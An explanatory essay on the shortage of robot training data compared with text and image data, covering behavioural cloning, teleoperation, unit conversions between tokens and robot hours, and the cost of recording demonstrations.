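# Why robots lack internet-scale training data, and what that means for teaching them

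## How language, image and robot models learn from data

In robot learning, robots learn how to behave from recorded examples or practice, instead of following rules and equations that engineers write for each task. The field borrows most of its methods from work on language and image models. Those models owe much of their ability to text and pictures that people had already put online. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) observes that no equivalent stock of good public robot data exists. This affects both how robots learn and how much work people have to do to teach them.

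The central learned program in the field is the policy, which takes in what the robot senses and outputs its next movement, usually many times a second. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop around the policy in which sensors measure the body and its surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller turns that action into commands, and the motors move the body, which changes what the sensors measure next. It distinguishes running a policy from training it. Training changes the policy's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour). While the robot works, new camera images change its next action but not the parameters.

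### What one training example contains

Most of the training described here repeats the same cycle, in which software gives the model an input, compares the output with a correct answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. Language, image and robot models differ in where the correct answer comes from.

For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the answer is the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. In the sentence "Lay the towel flat and fold it in half", the model reads everything up to "in" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to "half", so a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6. Nobody has to label the sentence, because the text already contains the next token. Every token after the first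 can serve as an answer, so a page of 1,000 tokens provides 999 training examples.

Image models need somewhat more human work than language models. A classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled with words such as "towel" or "mug". CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, avoided most of that labelling by learning to match pictures with the text that accompanied them online, which people had written for other purposes.

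A robot's training example pairs the camera images and joint positions at one moment with the movement command that followed, called the action label. In Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026), an open project that taught a two-armed robot to fold T-shirts, each example holds three camera images and 16 readings, covering seven joints and a gripper on each arm. The label is another 16 numbers, the positions that the joints and grippers should move to. The software saved 30 examples per second. A trajectory, or episode, is the ordered record of readings and commands from one whole attempt at a task, and people who fold laundry at home do not produce such records.

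By predicting the next frame in a video of someone folding a towel, a model can learn how the picture will change, much as a language model learns by predicting the next token. But the video doesn't include motor commands, because a person did the folding. *CLAP* (2026), a paper on video models that simulate robots, describes the lack of action labels in most internet-scale video as a general obstacle. Ajoundani (2026), in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, adds that such footage also isn't labeled with what the task was or how well it was going.

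Researchers have tried to estimate the missing labels. An inverse-dynamics model infers the command from the frames before and after it, and a latent action model assigns the change between two frames to one of a set of learned codes. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), these estimates are typically not accurate enough for imitating fine-grained tasks. Gripping the corner of a towel may be such a task, since an error of one centimetre would make the gripper miss the cloth.

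An action label also has to fit the robot's body. Roboticists call the body that a policy controls its embodiment, which includes the joints, hands, cameras and control rate. The humanoid GR-1 in *Open-TeleVision* (2024) takes 19 numbers per command: seven for each arm, one for each gripper and three for the neck. Hugging Face's robot takes 16. Both robots handle cloth, but a command for one has to be converted before the other can use it. A five-fingered human hand differs more from either robot than the robots differ from each other. Many robotics groups therefore have a small dataset of instructions, observations and actions and a much larger one in which the actions are missing, which is the starting point of *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026).

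### One towel, from recording to running policy

To teach a two-armed robot to fold a towel, a person often moves a pair of light "leader" arms, and the robot's own arms follow them joint by joint. *Open-TeleVision* breaks the fold into steps: pinch two corners, lift and fold, ease the towel towards the edge of the table, then pinch, lift and fold again. Meanwhile, the software saves the camera frames, the robot's joint readings and the angles of the leader arms. The tutorial *Robot Learning* (2025) explains that the leader arms' angles become the action labels because they capture where the person was steering at each instant. A trajectory produced this way by a person is called a demonstration.

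Researchers then cut the recording into pairs of observation and action. Hugging Face's demonstrations averaged about 83 seconds, so at thirty frames a second, one folded shirt yields roughly 2,500 pairs. These are less useful than 2,500 independent examples, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and all the pairs come from one piece of cloth that started in one position. The usual theory of learning from examples assumes independent samples, and *Robot Learning* warns that pairs from a trajectory are not independent. Shuffling them before training only partly helps.

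Training then proceeds by behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Write oₜ for the observation at time t, aₜ for the person's action, and π(oₜ) for the policy's output. Behavioural cloning looks for the parameters that minimise

average of L(π(oₜ), aₜ) over all pairs in the dataset,

where L measures how far the predicted action lies from the recorded one. A simple choice is the squared difference, summed over the joints. If the person sent the left elbow to 45 degrees and the policy's output is 47, that joint adds 4 to the error, and the update moves the output towards 45. No term in the formula refers to towels or to success. The policy gets credit for matching the person, and folding is supposed to follow from that.

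Most current policies predict a short sequence of future actions, called a chunk, rather than a single action. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) trained a towel-folding policy on 300 demonstrations. The policy took in the two latest observations and output 16 steps of actions. Hugging Face's policy outputs 30 steps, or one second of movement.

Squared error also works poorly when people do the same job in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach for the left corner first and the other half for the right, the output with the smallest average error lies between the corners, where there is nothing to grip. For this reason, *Robot Learning* recommends generative models, which represent a range of plausible actions and sample one, so the robot reaches for one corner or the other.

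Finally, the person lets go of the leader arms and the policy's output drives the motors. Hugging Face's model took 100 to 200 milliseconds to compute a chunk, so the software computed the next chunk while the robot carried out the current one. At this stage there is no recorded action to compare the output with, so the policy can only be judged by the state of the towel. A policy with a low prediction error can still fail, in part because small mistakes move the robot into positions that no demonstration covered.

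Policies trained on a few hundred demonstrations often fail. Qiu and Yu (2026), in *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning*, recorded 200 complete towel folds from random starting positions. The policy trained on them failed all 28 trials, mostly by picking up the towel and then stalling. They also recorded 300 demonstrations in stages, teaching the robot to grasp the towel, then to flatten it, then to fold it. The same model trained on these succeeded in 7 of 28 trials. Because both the number of demonstrations and their organisation changed, the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

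In *HandUMI* (2026), people recorded folds with grippers worn on their hands. The robot failed all 20 attempts after training on 101 episodes and succeeded in 12 of 20 after training on 562. The later episodes came from additional sessions and calibrations, so quantity may not explain the whole gain there either. Hugging Face's best policy folded a T-shirt in 18 of 20 trials, but only after about 130 hours of demonstrations and considerable work to select the best ones.

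### Pretraining, post-training and reinforcement learning

Few groups now train a policy from scratch. Most start with pretraining, which is broad training on a large mixed dataset, then use post-training to adapt the model to a particular task, robot or standard of behaviour. Language models go through the same two stages, with pretraining on a large amount of web text and post-training on a smaller set of selected answers and human ratings.

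Robotics usually combines the two stages in a vision-language-action model. This is a policy built from a model already trained on web images and text, which then learns to output robot actions. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reports that most such models learn by supervised training on images, language and actions together. Hugging Face post-trained one called π0.5 on folding. The model takes in camera images, joint angles and the words "fold the t-shirt". A two-billion-parameter component combines these inputs, and a 300-million-parameter component turns the result into movement.

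Web pretraining can teach such a model what a towel looks like, but it helps less with moving one. Gao and colleagues point out that being able to recognise a new cup is not enough to grip it. *HandUMI* offers a small check on this. On that project's robot, π0.5 folded the towel in none of 20 attempts straight from pretraining, and in 7 of 20 after post-training on the project's own recordings.

Reinforcement learning works without a recorded answer. The robot tries something, receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. More exactly, the policy should maximise the expected value of

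r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A trajectory in this setting includes the reward at each step, which a demonstration leaves out. The attraction is that a policy can become better than its teacher, whereas behavioural cloning can at most match the person it copies.

*Robot Learning* describes several difficulties with training on real hardware. An untrained policy may command dangerous speeds or drive one arm into the other, and if the task is folding a towel, somebody has to reset the towel after each attempt. Rewards are also hard to design. A single point for a folded towel is easy to define, but it comes so late that learning is slow. Points for partial progress require expert design and may reward unwanted behaviour.

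### Copying people and using their feedback

People can therefore teach a robot in two ways. They can show it what to do, and behavioural cloning trains it to copy them. Or they can give human feedback on what the robot has done, such as taking over when the gripper misses a corner, rating a finished fold out of five, or picking the neater of two attempts. Ratings and choices can train a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour. Reinforcement learning can then use those scores where no one has written a reward by hand.

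Human takeovers combine feedback with demonstration. In Hugging Face's project, an operator watched the policy run, paused it when it failed, steered the arms through a recovery and handed control back. The team then added the recoveries to the training data, along with the stretches that the robot had completed alone. The recoveries were feedback because they responded to particular failures, but the policy learned from them by copying. The team judged these corrections very useful, though it never tested them in isolation. A reward model can also be trained without human judgement. The same team trained one to estimate progress through the task, using only how far into a demonstration each frame came.

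Demonstrations and feedback differ mainly in what prompts the person to act. A demonstration needs no working policy, so people can record thousands before any training starts. People can give feedback only once there is behaviour to respond to, and they can focus it on the situations where the robot fails.

Whether a shortage of demonstrations favours learning from feedback depends on how severe the shortage is, whether easier ways of recording can relieve it, and how much a robot improves for each hour a person spends correcting or judging it. A common argument for feedback, particularly comparisons, is that demonstrations are scarce and each takes a person's time, while a comparison takes seconds and requires no skill with the leader arms. But feedback on a physical robot also requires a robot, a towel and someone to reset the table, so it may be scarce for many of the same reasons. And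 a policy that stalls in all 28 of its trials gives a judge little to choose between, which suggests that the robot has to learn some of the task by copying first.

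## How large the gap is, in tokens, hours and years

Language datasets are measured in tokens, image datasets in pictures, and robot datasets in hours or episodes. Estimating how far behind robots are therefore requires converting between units, and the choice of conversion can change the answer by a factor of tens of thousands. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which charts figures from the research group Epoch AI, warns that only systems within the same field can be compared directly.

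### What the datasets contain

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens, according to Potter. Today's largest models train on tens of trillions. Epoch AI lists 16 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. Its figure of 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is best left out of the comparison, because it lists only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day.

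The number of tokens in a text varies somewhat, because each developer's tokenizer cuts text differently. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, puts the model's training data at 12.5 trillion tokens, counted with the developers' own tokenizer. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers they compared.

Developers of language models also have more text available to train on. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, about eight times the size of Qwen3's training set, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes poor-quality text and allows for training on the rest more than once.

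Computer vision started with much smaller collections. ImageNet, first published in 2009, has about 14 million labelled pictures. CLIP used 400 million pictures paired with text from the web, and LAION-5B, a public dataset from 2022, has 5.85 billion such pairs.

Open X-Embodiment, which pools robot recordings from 21 institutions, contains over a million episodes, but they are short. Karl Pertsch, one of the organisers, put the total at about 2,000 hours in an interview with Davison (*The data gap that's holding back robotics*). That is roughly seven seconds per episode. *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) compares the main open datasets with its own, which has 40,543 episodes and 1,718 hours. This is about 4% as many episodes as Open X-Embodiment, but 86% as many hours. Because episode length varies so much, hours are a better unit for robot data, though still a rough one.

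Companies have collected more. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports about 10,000 hours of data for π0, the predecessor of the π0.5 model that Hugging Face used, and 20,000 for the newer LingBot-VLA. Scale AI, a company that sells training data, told Davison that it had collected over 100,000 hours in a single year. It gave no breakdown, and its data programme also serves self-driving cars and drones, so some of those hours may not involve robot arms. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) reports 22 years of data from package-sorting machines made by Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded.

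Papers can also report different hours for the same dataset. Choghari and colleagues list 350 hours for DROID, which was recorded in homes and other everyday settings. *RoboHarness* (2026) lists 1,007 hours of DROID in the training mix of a model called OpenWAM-α. Counting each camera's footage separately could produce a difference that large, but neither paper explains the discrepancy. The same mix includes 1,794 hours from AgiBot World, a large Chinese dataset. *Being-H0.5* (2026), a paper on a policy trained on human and robot recordings, lists only about 200 hours of tabletop manipulation for AgiBot World.

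| Dataset or model | Year | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Language** | | | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 300 billion tokens | Potter |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16 trillion tokens | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion tokens | Epoch AI |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion tokens | *Motif 3* |
| Usable public text (estimate) | 2024 | 300 trillion tokens | Villalobos and colleagues |
| **Vision** | | | |
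| ImageNet | 2009 | 14 million labelled images | its makers |
| CLIP | 2021 | 400 million image-text pairs | Epoch AI |
| ALIGN (Google) | 2021 | 1.6 billion image-text pairs | Epoch AI |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.85 billion image-text pairs | its makers |
| **Robots, open datasets** | | | |
| MT-Opt | 2021 | 800,000 episodes, 5,556 hours | Choghari and colleagues |
| Open X-Embodiment | 2023 | over 1 million episodes, about 2,000 hours | Choghari and colleagues; Davison |
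| DROID | 2024 | 76,000 episodes, 350 hours | Choghari and colleagues |
| AgiBot World | 2025 | 1,794 hours in one model's training mix | *RoboHarness* |
| ABC-130K | 2026 | 134,806 episodes, 3,553 hours | Choghari and colleagues |
| FineART | 2026 | 40,543 episodes, 1,718 hours | Choghari and colleagues |
| **Robots, company and pooled data** | | | |
| π0 | 2024 | about 10,000 hours | *Vision-Language-Action Models* |
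| Scale AI | 2025 | over 100,000 hours (claimed) | Davison |
| Ambi Robotics | 2025 | 22 years, or about 193,000 hours | Goldberg |
| Being-H0.5, robot data | 2026 | 14,000 hours, about a quarter simulated | *Being-H0.5* |
| LingBot-VLA | 2026 | 20,000 hours | *Vision-Language-Action Models* |
| **Video of people at work** | | | |
| Being-H0.5, human data | 2026 | 16,000 hours | *Being-H0.5* |
| GR00T N1.7 (Nvidia) | 2026 | 20,000 hours | *Vision-Language-Action Models* |

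### Goldberg's 100,000 years

The best-known measure of the gap comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. He estimated that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot, held about one year of data. At that rate of collection, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years. He credits the conversion from data to years to a 2024 post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, which developed π0. In a UC Berkeley News interview that appeared in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he gave 100,000 years as the reading time for the text alone.

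The text-only version is easy to reconstruct. Take a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, close to the 15.6 trillion that *Bayesian Inverse Physics for Neuro-Symbolic Robot Learning* (2025) gives for Meta's Llama 3. Assume 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 238 words a minute, which is typical for an adult reading silently:

15 trillion × 0.75 = 11.25 trillion words

11.25 trillion ÷ 238 = 47.3 billion minutes, or about 90,000 years.

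The 90,000-year figure assumes reading without a break. At eight hours a day, the same text would take 270,000 years. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would take about 216,000 years even with nonstop reading. Villalobos and colleagues use 0.8 words per token, which would raise the 90,000 years to 96,000. Goldberg's round number is therefore the right order of magnitude.

A year has 8,766 hours, so π0's 10,000 hours last 1.14 years. Measured in time, the text corpus is about 79,000 times larger.

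Goldberg's forecast of when the robot will arrive is less reliable than his conversion, because it assumes that collection continues at about one year of data per year. If Scale AI's claim is right, one company collected 11.4 years of data in a year. At that pace, collecting 90,000 years of data would take about 7,900 years, which is still far too long but less than a tenth of Goldberg's forecast.

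The forecast also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model. Goldberg expects it to need much more, because he considers physical skills more complex than language. That is possible, but the size of the text corpus doesn't show how much data a robot needs. Hugging Face's robot learned to fold a T-shirt from about 130 hours of demonstrations, although that was only one task. A child who is awake twelve hours a day accumulates 10,000 waking hours in a little over two years, so people evidently learn to use their hands with far less than 90,000 years of experience.

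### The same hours in other units

Language models learn from tokens, and a second of robot data can contain far more of them than a second of reading. Choghari and colleagues recorded FineART on a two-armed robot with 14 joint and gripper positions, which its controller updates 50 times a second. On a robot like that, 10,000 hours contain

10,000 × 3,600 seconds × 50 × 14 = 25.2 billion action numbers.

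This is about 600 times fewer than 15 trillion, rather than 79,000 times fewer.

Counting images narrows the gap much further. A vision model often cuts a picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and turns each patch into one token, which makes 256 tokens per frame. With three cameras and a new frame for every command, the total is

10,000 × 3,600 × 50 × 3 × 256 = 1.4 trillion visual tokens.

The text corpus is only 11 times larger than that. The calculation overstates the total a little, because it assumes 50 frames a second and the cameras on the FineART robot record 30. At 30 frames a second, the total falls to about 830 billion, and the text corpus is 18 times larger.

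Actual training runs can use far fewer tokens. *Being-H0.5* removed duplicates from its 14,000 hours of robot data and kept 30% of the frames, leaving 45.7 billion visual tokens. That is about 900 for each second of recording, compared with 38,400 in the calculation above. At the *Being-H0.5* rate, π0's 10,000 hours would come to 33 billion tokens.

*RoboHarness* reports that LingBot-VA, a model related to LingBot-VLA, was pretrained on about 16,000 hours of robot data and consumed 1.4 trillion tokens. That total can be larger than the dataset, because a model that goes through its data ten times consumes every token ten times, so the gap may not be as small as the total seems to suggest. Villalobos and colleagues also distinguish tokens consumed from tokens in the dataset for text.

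Another kind of conversion estimates information instead of counting patches. Villalobos and colleagues count one picture, or one second of video, as about 30 tokens of text, which is the geometric mean of two extremes. One study found that an image has at least as much information as about three tokens of text, while image encoders often use hundreds of tokens per image. At 30 tokens per second, 10,000 hours of video from a single camera are worth about 1.1 billion text tokens.

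The essay *Ultra Instinct* (2025) gives a still lower number. It cites estimates that people take in a billion bits a second through their senses and consciously perceive about 10 of them. Ten bits are enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 1,024, so a second of experience would count as one token.

| How to count | 10,000 robot hours | How many times larger is the text corpus? |
|---|---|---|
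| One token per second, as in *Ultra Instinct* | 36 million | 420,000 |
| Playing or reading time | 1.14 years | 79,000 |
| 30 text tokens per second of video, as in Villalobos and colleagues | 1.1 billion | 14,000 |
| Action numbers, 14 values at 50 a second | 25 billion | 600 |
| Visual tokens at the rate of *Being-H0.5* | 33 billion | 460 |
| Visual tokens, three cameras at 30 frames a second | 830 billion | 18 |
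| Visual tokens, three cameras at 50 frames a second | 1.4 trillion | 11 |

Published ratios vary too. *From Tokens to States* (2026) compares about a billion samples with recorded actions to 10 trillion text tokens, a ratio of 1 to 10,000. The samples come from driving simulators and game engines as well as robots. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that Open X-Embodiment has about 1/200,000 as many tokens as a large language corpus. If that corpus had 15 trillion tokens, Open X-Embodiment would have 75 million, or about ten for each second of its 2,000 hours. That count must leave out nearly everything in the camera images.

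### Why the answers differ so much

Most of the spread comes from repetition. At 30 frames a second, a gripper moving at ten centimetres a second travels about three millimetres between frames. Three cameras produce 768 new tokens for each frame interval, almost all describing the same table, towel and wall as the previous 768. Action numbers repeat too, because an arm holding still receives fifty nearly identical commands a second. Text is also repetitive, but rarely to this degree.

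Robot data can also be rich in images but poor in text. The robot recordings behind *Being-H0.5* contain 45.7 billion visual tokens but only 30 million text tokens. Choghari and colleagues found that adding text can help considerably. They had people divide every FineART episode into steps and describe each one, producing about 534,000 labels that added almost nothing to the size of the dataset. A policy trained with these labels followed spatial instructions in 100% of trials on one test, while a matched policy trained without them did so in 32%.

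A policy needs useful novelty, meaning situations and movements it can't already predict from the rest of its data, but no standard unit measures this. One rough substitute is counting tasks. MT-Opt has more hours than any of the open 2026 sets in the table but covers only 12 tasks, while ABC-130K covers 195 in about two-thirds as many hours. Another is counting the distinct descriptions of steps in the labels, of which FineART has 110,299 and ABC-130K has 7,977. Some of this difference may come from the labellers' habits, however. Choghari and colleagues warn that their comparison of objects partly reflects how specifically people named them.

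The comparison also understates text's lead, because developers usually report the size of a text corpus after filtering, while robot hours are often counted before it. Villalobos and colleagues believe that developers can train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without hurting a model much. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperation data ends up being useful for training.

The ratios of 11 and 18 are therefore the least informative in the table, because they count every repeated patch of wall in full. The ratio of 600 at least measures something that ordinary video lacks, but it also counts repetition. The real gap in useful data is probably larger than 600 times, though I can't tell from these figures how much larger.

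### Paxton's robot fleet

The roboticist Chris Paxton approached the problem from the other side in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*. He asked how long robots would need to collect 2 trillion useful tokens, the amount of text that Meta used for Llama 2 in 2023. He assumed ten frames a second and one useful token per frame, on the grounds that most of the hundreds of tokens in a real frame are redundant. One robot running without a pause would then need

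2 trillion ÷ 10 ÷ 31,557,600 seconds in a year ≈ 6,340 years.

Paxton's figure of 6,377 is a slip that doesn't affect the argument. Since no robot collects useful data every second of the day, he multiplied by ten and rounded up to 70,000 years. He then reduced this to 70 years with a fleet of 1,000 robots, to 7 with ten years of simulated data for every robot year, and to 0.7 with ten years of human video.

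The fleet is the safest of these steps, because 1,000 robots collect data 1,000 times as fast as one. But the robots also have to do different things, and Paxton points out that most robots already at work repeat one task in one place. He expects a year of varied data from 1,000 robots to cost about a billion dollars.

The other two reductions are harder to accept. If each robot year comes with ten simulated years and ten years of video, the total is 21 years of data, not 100. Dividing 70 by 21 gives 3.3 years instead of 0.7. Dividing by 100 is justified only if simulation and video multiply each other's value. Paxton says he assumes the benefits "stack", but he offers no evidence that they multiply.

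Paxton also treats a year of simulation or video as equal to a year on a robot. His ratios come from studies that mixed the sources in certain proportions, such as 10 real demonstrations with 1,000 simulated ones. The proportions the researchers used don't show how many simulated demonstrations can replace a real one. Paxton cautiously reduced that hundredfold ratio to ten. Still, if a year of simulation or video were worth only a tenth of a robot year, each robot year, together with the simulation and video added to it, would equal three robot years, and the fleet would need about 23 years.

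Raising the target from Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens to 15 trillion would make every estimate 7.5 times longer, so 3.3 years would become 25. But Paxton may be too pessimistic in counting a second of recording as 10 tokens. If it is worth 30, as Villalobos and colleagues assume for video, the time falls by two-thirds.

Even Paxton's most optimistic figure requires a lot of robot data. A thousand robots running for 0.7 years would log about 6 million hours. If a tenth of that is useful, that leaves about 600,000 hours, or 60 times what π0 had. Paxton argues convincingly that a large fleet could cut the time needed from millennia to years or decades, though at great expense. His estimate doesn't establish that it would take less than a year.

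### A million hours of human video

People can record themselves working without a robot, so video is the easiest way to add hours. A million hours would be 50 times the human video behind GR00T N1.7. Played nonstop, the footage would run for 114 years, and the ratio of 90,000 years of reading to it would be about 790, down from 79,000. At 30 text tokens a second, the video would amount to 108 billion tokens, about 1/140 of the text corpus. At 256 tokens per frame and 30 frames a second from one camera, it would amount to 27.6 trillion, nearly twice the size of the corpus.

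A million hours is not much by web standards. Villalobos and colleagues cite a figure of more than 500 hours of video uploaded to YouTube every minute, which adds up to a million hours about every 33 hours. At that rate, YouTube would gain about 30,000 years of video every year, which casts doubt on Goldberg's estimate that it contains about 35,000 years in total. But much of the footage on YouTube doesn't show hands at work, and little of it is filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing the task.

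A million hours of ordinary video would add nothing to the 25 billion action numbers in a robot dataset the size of π0's, because the video has no action labels. *Being-H0.5* estimated hand movements for its 16,000 hours of video, then filtered out unreliable or jittery estimates. Goldberg considers such estimates too imprecise for robot learning, because the problem of recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture remains unsolved.

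Much existing video also lacks depth measurements or detailed labels. *Being-H0.5* cites Egocentric-10K, which has 10,000 hours of industrial work filmed from the worker's viewpoint but no annotations or depth measurements. In some smaller sets, the labels mark the start and end of a clip but not the moment when a hand touches an object. For its own recordings, the *Being-H0.5* team added a depth camera and had people press a foot pedal to mark such events.

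Ordinary video doesn't record force either. A camera may show fingers closing on a towel but not how hard they squeeze. Hao-Shu Fang, who built a robot dataset with force and touch sensors, told Davison that data from those sensors lets a model learn when contact begins and how to adjust to it. Pertsch, speaking to Davison, called human data alone "not a silver bullet" and expected robots to need a large amount of their own data for fine control.

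## Why robot data has to be made one recording at a time

Most of the data used to train language and image models was a by-product of things people did for their own reasons, such as writing reviews and forum posts or photographing furniture they wanted to sell. Developers still had to pay to copy, filter and store it. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) contrast this with robot learning, where an observation paired with an action and its physical result doesn't exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator.

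Every hour of robot data requires a robot, a space for it to work in and usually a person to control it. Ben Levin of Scale AI told Davison that collecting the data takes purpose-built facilities.

### A teleoperation session

People usually make demonstrations by teleoperation, which starts with building a rig. *DROID* (2024), the paper on the dataset of the same name, describes a rig that 13 institutions copied exactly so that every robot would respond to commands in the same way. It has a Franka arm, a small computer for the arm's controller, a laptop for the recording software and a pair of hand controllers from a Meta Quest 2 headset. The software recorded the arm's actions 15 times a second. Fifty people on three continents used these rigs. Karl Pertsch, one of the researchers, told Davison that a colleague spent much of his time driving robots around in rented vans.

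The operator then has to calibrate the equipment. For the control interface in *SuperSuit* (2026), this took about ten minutes for each hardware configuration, plus three minutes whenever the operator or the workspace changed. For each attempt, the operator lays out the towel, steers the robot through the fold, saves or rejects the recording, and puts everything back.

Much of the time an operator spends recording demonstrations produces no data. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 episodes of each of five two-armed tasks, including towel folding. Each episode took 36 to 65 seconds of the operator's time, depending on the task, and yielded 11 to 28 seconds of data. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports a similar 48 seconds per demonstration, including resets, so 150 demonstrations took two hours. Teleoperating two robots together is slower. In *Duet* (2026), each successful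 recording took 228 seconds on average, though the researchers timed only ten recordings per task.

Some rigs also need a second person. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports that two people recorded about 14 minutes of demonstration for each hour that each of them worked.

Other staff then check and label the recordings. At a centre in Wuhan, employees review the video and add a note such as "turn left" every few seconds, according to Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026). Zhang and colleagues assume that reviewers discard a quarter of all episodes, a figure they took from a data vendor.

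Published collection rates can be higher than a new team should expect. The *SuperSuit* rate includes failed attempts and resets but leaves out setup and label correction, and the only operator had about 1,000 hours of experience. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), a group linked to the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, followed six operators as they learned. The operators went from 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks. A centre that keeps hiring new operators would spend much of its time at the lower rates.

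### Controls, delay and touch

Leader arms match the robot joint for joint, so a robot with different joints needs a different pair. Exoskeletons, which the operator wears, can work similarly, but their weight and calibration make the operator's work harder. Hand controllers are lighter, and they work with many robots because software converts the hand's position into joint angles. With some of them, an operator who runs out of reach has to disconnect the controls, move the hand back and reconnect, which leaves a pause in the recording.

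Hand controllers become awkward when the operator has to move a robot's base, waist and head as well as its two arms. In the Maniformer tests, operators had the robot pick an item off the floor and place it on a table behind it. The median time was 35.7 seconds when they used hand controllers for everything, and 16.7 seconds when software moved the waist and a headset steered the base and head. But the headset also shortens the time a person can keep working. Operators wearing one felt discomfort after about 19 minutes on average, compared with 62 minutes for those using an ordinary screen.

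Delay between the operator's movement and the picture also slows the operator down. In a simulated test, operators took about 13 seconds to bring the gripper to a target two centimetres across. With 200 milliseconds of added delay they took 26 seconds, and with 800 milliseconds they took about 62. They overshot, waited for the picture to catch up, then moved back.

The operator often can't feel what the robot touches, which Potter considers a reason teleoperation may not produce good data on dexterous work. Someone folding a towel by hand can feel whether they're holding one layer of cloth or two, while an operator has to judge from a camera image.

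An arm that yields to contact can make up for some of this. The Maniformer team had an experienced operator open a door 30 times with a robot that yielded when the door resisted, and 30 times with one that held rigidly to the commanded position. The yielding robot succeeded every time and the rigid one in 83% of trials. In a typical attempt, the peak force was 34.6 newtons with the yielding robot and 120.5 with the rigid one. The team estimates that 18.5% of its 207,030 hours of recordings involve tasks that require this kind of control.

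Problems with the controls can carry over into the policy. Policies trained on demonstrations with unnecessary detours reproduced about 90% of the extra distance. An operator may also act on something the robot can't see. In one test, the operator could see a block outside the robot's camera view and reached for it with the nearer arm. The resulting policy picked the correct arm in half of its trials, no better than guessing. When operators made the robot lean over and look first during the demonstrations, the policy picked the correct arm in all 30 trials. More recordings of the first kind wouldn't have helped, because they don't contain the information the operator used to choose an arm.

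### What an hour of usable data costs

Zhang and colleagues give enough detail to work out a price. Suppose that:

- the operator earns $40 an hour, within the range of $22 to $55 that they found in job advertisements;
- each episode takes 50 seconds of the operator's time and yields 20 seconds of data, near the middle of their measured ranges;
- reviewers discard 25% of episodes;
- supervision and review add 45% to the operator's pay;
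- processing costs $0.30 for each usable episode.

One hour of the operator's time then gives

3,600 ÷ 50 = 72 episodes, of which 54 are usable

54 × 20 seconds = 18 minutes of usable data

$40 × 1.45 + 54 × $0.30 = $74.20

$74.20 ÷ 0.3 hours = $247 per usable hour.

Zhang and colleagues arrived at $217 to $358 for their five tasks, with an average of $286. The result ranged from $190 to $520, depending on the assumptions about wages, discards and review.

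These figures exclude the robot, the premises, setup and training. A $30,000 rig that lasted for 6,000 operator-hours would add $5 per operator-hour, or about $17 per usable hour, so at American wages the labour costs far more than the hardware. If every reset were 20 seconds shorter, the operator would produce 30 minutes of usable data in an hour instead of 18, and the cost would fall to $170.

Zhang and colleagues also got a quote from China of about 800 yuan ($117) an hour for a full service. Lower wages presumably explain part of the difference. The Standard's *China’s embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* reports that Chinese companies offer about 20 yuan ($3) an hour to people who record tasks with wearable sensors. If teleoperators earned the same, the operator and supervision would cost only about $15 per usable hour in the example above. Most of the $117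 would then go on robots, premises, profit and other things.

The comparison needs caution because Zhang and colleagues are promoting simulated recordings as a replacement for teleoperation. They made the American estimate with help from an AI model and relied partly on a vendor's figures. The estimate still gives a reasonable idea of the scale. At $117 an hour, the 10,000 hours behind π0 would cost about $1.2 million, which many companies could afford. Recording for 90,000 years, the time it would take to read 15 trillion tokens, would cost about $92 billion.

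### Why money alone doesn't close the gap quickly

Recording an hour of teleoperation takes at least an hour, while a computer can copy a year of text in seconds. Teleoperation also tends to slow the task down. *RoboPaint* (2026) found that it took 2.57 times as long as doing the task by hand for simple pick-and-place, and up to 5.33 times as long for harder tasks such as folding clothes. *Duet* reports an average of 5.4 times, and *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) about five. All three papers propose alternatives to teleoperation, but their figures are close. To collect data faster, a team needs more robots and operators, so the cost rises roughly in proportion to the amount of data.

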